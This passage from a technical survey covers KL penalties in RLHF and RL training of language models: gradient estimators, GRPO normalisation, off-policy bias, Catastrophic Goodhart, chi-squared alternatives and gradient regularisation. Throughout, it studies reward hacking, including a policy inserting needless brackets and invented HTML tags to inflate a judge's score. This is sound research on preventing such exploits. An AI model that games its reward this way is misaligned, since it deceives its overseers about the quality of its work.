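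It is less clear why the correct gradient gave more accurate models. Shah and colleagues compared the placements at equal β, but raising β lowered accuracy in both stable placements, so a penalty that restrains the policy less will look better. A comparison at equal KL would have been more informative. With k3 in the loss, the policy had a lower forward KL from the reference, as expected, since that gradient reduces forward KL. With k1 in the reward, it had lower entropy (less random output). Shah and colleagues conclude that neither measurement explains the gap in accuracy.

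As in Tang and Munos's test on MATH, a program judged the answers in all these runs. This isolates the error in the KL but leaves out reward-model errors, the main reason for having a penalty in RLHF. When the reward can't be fooled as a learned reward model can, a policy that drifts a long way has usually just become better at the task. This fits the result of Shah and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs and found that having no penalty worked best. The runs therefore cannot show how often a wrong gradient lets an overrated response dominate the policy's output, or whether k3 in the loss would still come second if the reward had errors to exploit.

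### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

Putting k1 in the reward is not safe in every algorithm. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues, reports that it led to collapse in GRPO. Shah and colleagues used RLOO for the runs above and Dr. GRPO for their asynchronous ones, and neither algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO does, so it also divides the penalty when the penalty is in the reward.

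Suppose β is 0.001 and the log-ratios of the responses in a group have a standard deviation of 5 nats. If half the answers are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the penalty. If all the answers are correct, the rewards differ only in their penalties, so their standard deviation is 0.005, and dividing by it multiplies the penalties by 200. Once the policy has learned to answer a question, the penalty therefore suddenly pushes it much harder towards the reference on that question.

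Yao and colleagues describe the division as a change of objective. For a question that the policy answers correctly with probability p, dividing by √(p(1 − p)) turns the gradient of p into the gradient of 2 · arcsin √p. If the developer adds a penalty to the reward before dividing, the update for each question taken alone still points in the direction of the ordinary objective, reward minus β times the KL, but the step size can vary enormously between questions. The resulting objective is not 2 · arcsin √p minus β times the KL. Whether that counts as distortion depends on the objective the developer intended, but the jump from 2 to 200 is a problem either way.

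To fix this, they compute the advantage from the rewards alone and then subtract, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. This accounts for the effect of early tokens on later ones, which a token-level loss omits. In their main test with a large model, the method raised pass@16, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. It also kept entropy higher and drift lower than the usual penalties in the loss did.

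### Samples from an older policy

So far the samples have come from the current policy. When they come from an older one, all four placements, including k1 in the reward, give a biased gradient for whole responses. This is because the policy-gradient identity averages over the current policy's responses, and the older policy produces some of those too often and others too rarely.

PPO's ratio ρ, known as an importance ratio, corrects for this at a single token. For a whole response, the ratio is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If these are independent, with mean 1 and variance v, the variance of the product over T tokens is

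(1 + v)^T − 1

With v = 0.01, a typical token's probability has changed by only 10%. The variance of the product is 1.7 over 100 tokens but about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, a trainer would need about 21,000 responses to reduce the standard deviation of the average ratio to 1, which is as large as the ratio's expected value.

Most trainers therefore use only the current token's ratio. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this substantially reduces variance but introduces bias. Multiplying the ratios of all tokens up to the current one would avoid the bias.

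The bias comes from the text before the token. Suppose the old policy began responses with A or B equally often, and the current policy begins with A 80% of the time. After A, the current policy and the reference continue identically, but after B, their continuations differ by 2 nats. The current policy's KL over the tokens after the first is therefore 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 nats. But half of the old samples begin with B, and a ratio for each later token doesn't correct this. If those later ratios are all 1, the estimate is about 1 nat.

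A biased update may still lead to the right policy. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) combines one ratio per token with the full sum of current and later log-ratios. It proves that, for samples from any mixture of older policies, the average update is zero only at the exact optimum, provided those policies cover enough responses and the model is flexible enough. The update is zero at the optimum for the same reason as with the squared log-ratio of whole responses.

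Their practical method departs from the theorem by clipping each log-ratio, summing the penalty terms over only a limited number of later tokens, and normalising the advantages. Leaving out the more distant terms adds bias, but in their tests it reduced noise and gave better results than the full sum. On Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the method beat a GRPO baseline with no penalty for moving away from the initial model in all seven off-policy comparisons. The largest gain was 2.58 percentage points, averaged over eight mathematics tests. With on-policy samples, the two performed about equally.

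### Training while the samples lag behind

Asynchronous systems keep generating text while the trainer updates the policy, so some of the training text comes from an older version of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They set the asynchrony level, roughly how many updates generation may lag behind the trainer, to 5, 10 and 20. They used a small KL penalty (β = 0.005) and trained for up to 350 steps.

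Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. It was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss and with k3 in the reward. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again gave better final models than k3 in the loss. A milder test on MATH split each batch of 1,024 into four mini-batches of 256, so the later updates used samples from a slightly older policy. Training with k1 in the reward stayed stable, but training with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward was more unstable than with fresh samples.

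The penalty in these runs measures distance from the initial model, not from the version that generated the samples, so it probably helps indirectly. If the old and new policies both stay close to the initial model, they cannot be very far from each other, and the importance ratios stay nearer to 1. k1 in the loss fails for a simpler reason. On old samples, it pushes the policy away from its own earlier outputs.

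Other groups penalise distance from the recent policy directly. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used this penalty in GRPO runs that started from scratch, with β = 0.04. When the reward was rare and came only at the end, removing the penalty made the error rise during training instead of falling. Bai, Yao and Zhang likewise reset their reference at intervals, and their method kept improving in runs where two methods without a KL term collapsed. Such a penalty limits the size of each change, but over time the policy can still move any distance from the original model. It would therefore do little to keep responses within a reward model's training data.

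*PrAg-PO* (2026) found that raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of long GRPO runs on mathematics but substantially lowered accuracy.

### Gradient spikes in diffusion language models

Using k3 in the loss fails most clearly with diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over many passes. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole response as one action. The probability of a response from such a model is not a simple left-to-right product of token probabilities, so the paper replaces the response's log-probability with the ELBO, a lower bound that the trainer estimates by masking random words and predicting them.

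When k3 is applied to a whole response, it contains the exponential of a sum over all the tokens. If the reference's ELBO for a response is 10 nats above the policy's, only 0.04 nats per token over 256 tokens, k3 is about 22,000 and k2 is 50. Their multipliers in the gradient are about −22,000 and −10, respectively. Errors in the ELBO widen the gap. If the estimated difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the error multiplies the exponential by 90 on average but adds only 4.5 to k2.

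Ou and colleagues trained a model on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles with each of the three estimates in the loss. With k3, the KL estimate and the gradient had rare, extreme spikes, and the reward stayed low. With k1, the reward rose at first and then fell to zero, while the estimated KL became negative, which a true KL cannot be. They used each batch for eight updates, so most of the k1 updates were on old samples and lowered the probability of what the model had written. Only k2 trained smoothly, and it reached the highest reward.

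They also checked whether k2 deserved the credit for their method's results by putting it into d1, an earlier method that works token by token:

| Method | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 with k3 | 26.7% | 24.1% | 15.9% |
| d1 with k2 | 26.3% | 23.1% | 18.8% |
| Ou and colleagues' method with k2 | 92.7% | 84.7% | 80.5% |

The figures are Sudoku accuracies at three response lengths. The choice of estimator made little difference for d1, the token-level method, perhaps because the exponential of a single token's log-ratio is rarely very large. But d1 learned so little on this task that it was a weak test of any penalty.

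### DeepSeek-V3.2's corrected estimate

DeepSeek had popularised k3 in the loss, and it changed the formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later model. The new penalty for each token is

ρ · (r − 1 − log r)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, and r is again π_ref/π. This is the correction that Zhang and colleagues had derived. If the software differentiates both factors, the r terms cancel:

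∇(ρ · k3) = ρ · k3 · ∇log π + ρ · (1 − r) · ∇log π = ρ · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

DeepSeek's stated reason for the change is the behaviour of plain k3 on tokens that the policy has learned to avoid but the reference still likes. Their gradients have no upper limit, and according to the report the resulting noise builds up, degrades later samples and makes training unstable. Take a token with a probability of 0.001 under the current policy, 0.01 under the old one and 0.5 under the reference:

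| Penalty in the loss | Multiplier of ∇log π |
|---|---|
| Plain k3 | −499 |
| ρ · k3, with ρ treated as a constant | −49.9 |
| ρ · k3, with ρ differentiated too | −0.62 |

The mistake in the middle row is easy to make, because a programmer who thinks of ρ as a weight may mark it as a constant. This corrects for the old samples, but the gradient is still that of the forward KL.

DeepSeek calls the new gradient unbiased. It is unbiased for the next-token KL after a given text, but the texts still come from the old policy, and the loss still omits each token's influence on later ones. DeepSeek argues for the correction but reports no run that isolates it, and it made several other changes for stability at the same time. One change drops a response from the policy update if its advantage is negative and the current policy has moved too far from the one that sampled it. Another, for models that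 send each token through only some of their parts, makes the trainer use the same parts that were active during generation.

Unlike the academic comparisons, this training used a generative reward model, a language model that grades answers against written criteria, to score general tasks. Programs scored the reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek found that different domains needed different strengths of KL penalty, and that mathematics did best with a weak penalty or none. DeepSeek does not report separate results for the corrected penalty on the general tasks, where reward-model errors and KL errors could combine.

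### What training libraries use

*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) also multiplies k3 by the ratio, but the older form remains common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation puts k3 in the loss. It advises developers to put k1 in the reward until libraries adopt the corrected estimate. The guide relies on earlier studies, so it is not an independent replication, and its advice does not mention GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Its statement that k3 in the loss "barely regularizes" is also stronger than Shah and colleagues' results support, since that placement kept their asynchronous runs stable.

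PyTorch's reinforcement learning library uses k3 for the penalty in its GRPO loss, according to the documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*. In other libraries the developer can choose. Shah and colleagues list the settings that give k1 in the reward:

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
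| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

A fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL term from the loss altogether.

Two libraries can train a model differently even when they use the same estimate and the same β. *What Broke & Why* reports that the same recipe gives different results in TRL, verl and Open-R1 because their defaults for averaging the loss differ. Suppose a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 900. If the code averages within each response first, each token in the short response has a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one has a weight of 1/1,800. If it averages over all tokens at once, every token has a weight of 1/1,000.

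## 2024 to 2026: whether even an exact KL penalty is enough

Even if a trainer computes the reverse KL and its gradient exactly, a rare response that the reward model overrates can still add more reward than the penalty subtracts, as in the example of the one-in-a-million nonsense response. Starting in 2024, researchers worked out how bad this can get and tested whether a different penalty, or no penalty, does better.

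### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Its results depend on how quickly very large errors become rare. They do so at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one. If the proxy reward of the reference policy's responses is heavy-tailed, then for any proxy-reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

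The proof moves a small amount of probability into the far tail. For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻² under the reference policy. A new policy draws from that tail with probability t^(−1/2), and otherwise writes as the reference policy does below t. Errors in this tail average 2t, so the proxy gain is about 2t · t^(−1/2) = 2√t. The KL is at most the new tail probability times the logarithm of one over the old one:

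KL ≤ t^(−1/2) · ln(t²) = 2 · ln(t) / √t

| t | Share of responses from the tail | Proxy gain | KL at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 20 | 0.92 |
| 10⁴ | 1% | 200 | 0.18 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01% | 20,000 | 0.004 |

The gain grows without limit while the KL shrinks to zero. Raising β doesn't prevent this. Even with β = 100, far above any value in use, the penalty in the last row is about 0.4 points, compared with a gain of 20,000. The formula for π⋆ also fails, because Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite for every β.

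If the reward model's error is unrelated to the true reward, the average true reward doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues also prove a version without this assumption. If the true reward is light-tailed, any policy with a KL divergence near zero from the starting policy has an average true reward close to the starting policy's.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the second row, the reference policy would write a response from the tail once in 100 million samples, while Ziegler and colleagues' main runs had 2 million episodes. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL, which might still let the true reward rise.

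### Light tails help only if the errors are independent

When the error has light tails, a small KL does limit how much a policy can raise the average error. If the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 0.61 at a KL of 0.18 nats and about 0.09 at 0.004 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β goes to zero. The exact optimum shows why. It multiplies each response's probability by

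exp((true reward + error) / β) = exp(true reward / β) · exp(error / β)

Under independence, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true rewards, so the policy improves as if the reward model were perfect. The error only increases the KL divergence needed to achieve the same improvement.

Real errors are probably not independent, and weaker assumptions can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true reward. But to score above 10, a response needs either a true reward above 10, which is ten standard deviations out, or an error of about 9, which is only four and a half. Almost every top-scoring response is therefore of the second kind, with a true reward of at most 1. (The paper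 says that the average true reward tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It tends to 1, because responses near 1 need the smallest error, but either way it stops growing.)

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13 nats and raise its average score by about 0.02 points.

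Heavy tails seem unlikely to explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the true reward, with the features that raised the proxy score also making responses worse.

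### What a limit on the score prevents

If all scores lie within a fixed range, the policy can't gain unlimited reward at vanishing KL. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

change in average reward ≤ range · √(KL / 2)

For scores that span 10 points, a KL of 0.004 nats allows the average score to change by at most 0.45. At 10 nats the formula allows a change of 22 points, which is more than the whole range, so it gives no useful limit. Bounding the scores rules out the infinite case, but a rare response can still score a few points too high. In the example with dull, good and bad responses, the proxy scores were all between 0 and 4, and the policy still fell below the reference in true reward at 0.74 nats.

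Real language models write responses of limited length, so their rewards are technically bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as heavy-tailed if it behaves that way up to very large values. They also warn against clipping a reward that should be heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading program trained on clipped profits has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

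### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π, π_ref) = E[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − 1

A response that has become a million times more likely contributes 13.8 to the KL average and a million to the χ² average. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² is about t, so it rises to 100 million in the row where the KL falls to 0.004. A weighted χ² penalty would therefore stop this sequence of policies. But because the error in this example has infinite variance, other policies could still gain without limit at a fixed χ², though extremely slowly.

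With a penalty of (β/2) · χ², the optimal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows in proportion to reward, not exponentially. At β = 0.1, the nonsense response that the reward model overrates by 2 points becomes 21 times more likely, and the policy writes it 21 times in a million. Under the KL penalty, the policy wrote it 99.8% of the time. The dull, good and bad responses show the same contrast:

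| β | KL: probability of the bad response | KL: true reward | χ²: probability of the bad response | χ²: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.33 | 3% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.13 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 91% | −0.84 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −1.00 | 32% | 0.35 |

The same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, but the χ² penalty still does better when each is used with its best β. The true reward never rises above 0.34 with the KL penalty, while it reaches 0.76 with the χ² penalty at β = 0.34. The χ² penalty has this advantage because the bad response is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy produced the bad response 10% of the time instead of 1%, and the dull response correspondingly less often, the optimal policy under the χ² penalty at β = 1 would produce the bad response 43% of the time.

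### The guarantee and its limits

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this idea into a training method with a guarantee. (This is a different Huang from the one whose team rebuilt PPO.) Their argument starts from the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, ε². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the new policy's responses is at most

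√((1 + χ²) · ε²)

χ² therefore measures how far accuracy on the old responses carries over to the new ones. In the three-response example, ε is 0.5. The KL-optimal policy at β = 0.5 has a KL of only 3.94 nats, but 1 + χ² is 83, which allows an average error of 4.6 points. The actual average error is also 4.6.

From this, Huang and colleagues prove that their method's true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount that shrinks as √(C/n), where n is the number of human comparisons and C is 1 + χ² for the comparison policy. With enough comparisons, the method therefore does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, or better. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The bound for Huang and colleagues' method contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, which they attribute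 to the Bradley-Terry model. They also don't know how to choose the ideal β from data.

The guarantee is weak for heavily trained policies. 1 + χ² is never less than e^KL, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Stiennon and colleagues' summarisers had KLs of at least 14 nats, so their 1 + χ² was above a million, and the bound allows errors more than 1,000 times ε. A large χ² permits disastrous errors but does not make them likely, and people still preferred these summarisers' output.

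The method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Wherever DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

and clips the resulting difference between the two responses. The logarithm has to stay because a pure χ² penalty can give a response zero probability, as the max in its formula shows, and DPO's algebra then breaks down.

Huang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three seeds per setting, and GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline:

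| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated bad settings far better. At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference is smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO also kept the policy closer to the reference at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from simply having the stronger penalty.

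### When the proxy only correlates with the truth

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached the same divergence from a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

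true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

For example, if the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 standard deviations and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 1 standard deviation. With the same proxy gain but a χ² of 25, the bound is negative, so the policy may be worse than before. The correlation summarises all the reward model's errors on ordinary responses, so the bound needs no assumption about tails or independence beyond finite variances. But a developer has to estimate the correlation from true rewards, which are expensive to collect.

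Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Each figure is the median of five seeds at the best penalty weight:

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The gap between the two penalties was half as large as the variation between KL runs with different random seeds. Using either penalty mattered much more than the choice between them. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of weights, which helps developers who can't tune the weight against the true reward.

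In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues found it more important to penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in the actions it chooses. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step gradually led to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on actions alone did no better than the base policy, but either divergence did well when applied to states and actions together. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

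### KL and the loss of variety

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy's output varied. *A Comedy of Estimators* cites a 2026 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues with the opposite view in its title, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. In mode collapse, a policy's output narrows to a few kinds of response.

The exact optimum allows this even without any estimation error. For two responses a and b,

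π⋆(a) / π⋆(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If two responses have equal rewards and the reference policy produces one 99 times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too, so the penalty doesn't make the rarer response more likely. If the rewards differ at all, a small β magnifies the difference. At β = 0.001, the weight in Tang and Munos's mathematics test, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the reference policy's odds of the higher-reward response by about 22,000.

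*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability. This is correct, but that probability can be one in a billion, which is too low for users to see the response in practice.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which favours concentrating probability on the best outcome. The KL penalty opposes this tendency but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.99 would then appear almost equally often. This doesn't correct a flawed reward model, however. If the reward model gave a bad response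 4 and the two alternatives 0 and 1, the bad response would get 80% of the probability.

### Training with no anchor

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. DAPO has no KL term, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also left it out for rewards that follow fixed rules, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. The argument for dropping it is that it slows learning, and Gao and colleagues had found that it brought no measurable gain in gold reward at a given KL.

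When a program checks the answer, the reward usually stays reliable however far the policy moves, which is not true of a learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues tested both cases with the same Qwen2.5 models and the same school mathematics problems, changing only who marked the answers. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test questions:

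| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

When a program scored the outputs, removing the KL penalty did no harm and helped the smaller model. When a judge scored them, removing the penalty reduced the larger model to 1.9%, far below where it started. The smaller model learned to add unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores. The results for the larger model seem to come from single runs, but a fall from 37.5% to 1.9% is too large for the random seed to explain.

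Rule-based rewards can also go wrong. The program gave part of the reward for correct formatting, and without a penalty the smaller model optimized for formatting at the expense of correct answers. In a separate test on the harder MATH problems, accuracy on the most difficult group fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group continued to improve.

### Moving the anchor

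A less drastic option is to keep the penalty but reset the reference policy to the current one at intervals. If training reaches the exact optimum between resets, each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after i stages

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(i · r(y) / β)

This is the optimum for a single stage with weight β/i, so in theory resets are a slow way of lowering β. The nonsense response had a probability of 2% at β = 0.2, and a second stage at the same β would raise it to 99.8%.

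Resetting the reference model worked better in actual training. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, reset the reference at fixed intervals, and judged the summaries with a gold reward model. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and that of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 54.1% to 70.2%. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model didn't benefit (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). For the Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets, so the path of training must have mattered as well as the final optimum.

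They examined the size of the gradient to find the reason. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and the reward rose. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Resetting too early would miss this second phase.

### Penalising steep gradients

Gradient regularisation aims for the same effect directly. It maximises

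E[r(x, y)] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that an exploit often sits on a narrow peak. A particular arrangement of brackets may fool a judge, while a nearly identical answer without it scores much lower. Penalising the gradient steers the policy towards broad peaks, where small changes to its parameters cost little reward.

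Ackermann and colleagues connect broad peaks to accuracy in three steps. A small gradient favours parameters around which the average reward is nearly flat. Under their assumptions, a policy with such parameters seldom writes responses whose close neighbours have very different proxy scores. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, each such pair reveals an error, so fewer pairs mean fewer errors.

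The proof covers policies whose actions are continuous and normally distributed, but language models choose discrete tokens. It also doesn't cover smooth errors. A reward model that gives a steady bonus for length has no narrow peak at long answers, so gradient regularisation could lead the policy to long answers as readily as to any others. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flat but wrong regions could cause reward hacking, though they saw none in their tests. The penalty also needs tuning because a policy can reduce its gradient by settling where all its responses score alike, and Razin and colleagues had shown that a small gradient means slow learning.

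The extra computation is modest. The trainer calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, recalculates it on the same responses, and uses the difference to estimate how the gradient's size changes. In one setup, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm's general instructions, with separately tuned settings and early stopping for each. The figures are win rates against reference responses:

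| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets with a KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation performed best at every model size, but its lead was clear only for the largest model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the whole process was repeated with three supervised models and three reward models. The advantage of gradient regularisation was larger when the reward model was less accurate, as one would expect if the method works by avoiding errors. With the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation. On the school mathematics problems, gradient regularisation raised accuracy under the judge to 41.0% and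 67.8%, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty.

GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the AlpacaFarm reward models and judged the final responses. If it wrongly favours some habit, responses with that habit would win more often, and we couldn't tell from the win rate whether they were really better. The mathematics results don't have this weakness, because a program checked the test answers.

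### What the KL penalty still does well

The KL penalty takes little compute to estimate from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. A χ² penalty on whole responses would make the sampling problem worse, because a single sample can dominate a batch's estimate. A response with a log-ratio of 20 contributes 20 to an estimate of the KL and 485 million to an estimate of χ². Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on states and actions needs a separate network to estimate the divergence.

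It also keeps text readable. Without it, Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment policy had written gibberish.

The exact formula for the KL optimum makes other work possible, including DPO. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) extends the formula to several reference policies. A weighted geometric mean of these policies replaces the single reference policy in π⋆, so a response becomes rare if any one of them gives it almost no probability. The same paper cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that, under KL regularisation, the bound on the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Four times the data therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, whereas it would only halve a 1/√n bound.

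That faster rate applies to the gap on the penalised objective, not on true reward alone. Proofs of this kind also need some form of coverage. One version assumes that no policy within a certain KL of the reference makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. A small KL doesn't ensure a small C. In the second row of the heavy-tailed example, the policy has a KL below 0.2 nats but makes some responses a million times more likely.

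A KL penalty can also stabilise training when the samples come from an older policy, as in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs. Ackermann and colleagues used each batch for a single update, so their experiments don't show whether gradient regularisation could replace the penalty in that setting.

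## 2026: one bound for reward-model error and KL clipping

Researchers had mostly analysed reward-model errors and KL errors separately. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) combines them in one inequality. The inequality puts an upper limit on the gap between the score a developer measures for a finished policy and the score the policy would get with the true reward and the exact KL. It also accounts for clipping the log-ratio, which makes the penalty easier to estimate but weaker. This Tang is not the one who derived the KL gradients with Munos.

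### Why developers clip the log-ratio

The log-ratio of a response, ℓ = log π(y) − log π_ref(y), has no limit in either direction, so a few extreme responses can dominate a batch's estimate of the KL. Code that puts the log-ratio inside an exponential, as k3 does, can also overflow, because 32-bit arithmetic cannot hold the exponential of a number much above 88. A simple remedy is to replace ℓ with

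ℓ_τ = clip(ℓ, −τ, τ)

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Tang and colleagues call this a popular approach and cite PPO as a precedent. But PPO's clip limits each update, whereas clipping ℓ limits the penalty for the policy's total drift from the reference.

Drift beyond τ adds no further penalty. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million nonsense response by 2 points. With β = 0.2 and the exact KL, the optimal policy writes that response about 2% of the time. If the trainer clips at τ = 5, the penalty on any response is at most βτ = 1 point. The nonsense response still gains at least 1 point after the penalty, so the optimal policy writes it more than 99% of the time.

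The effect of clipping also depends on whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. With a clipped k1 in the reward, a response beyond the threshold still incurs a penalty of βτ, which discourages it somewhat. If the software differentiates a clipped estimate in the loss, the gradient beyond the threshold is zero, so the penalty no longer discourages such responses.

*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) describes this second case in a model that does part of its reasoning in hidden states instead of words. Clipping each token's log-ratio before computing k3 prevented overflow, but the penalty no longer restrained tokens that drifted past the limit. Jung reports that a small group of these tokens typically kept drifting before a collapse and eventually caused the whole policy to drift.

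Jung's fix uses k3 when the log-ratio is within the limits and extends it as a straight line beyond them. With limits of ±5, the slope stays at about 147 on the side where k3 grows exponentially and just under 1 on the other, so the penalty still has a gradient for every token beyond the limits. (Jung's formula reverses the sign of Schulman's log-ratio, which would put the steep side on tokens that have become more likely.) The full method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 27.29% to 29.01%, but it included three other stabilising changes, so this gain does not isolate the effect of the new penalty.

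### The three parts of the bound

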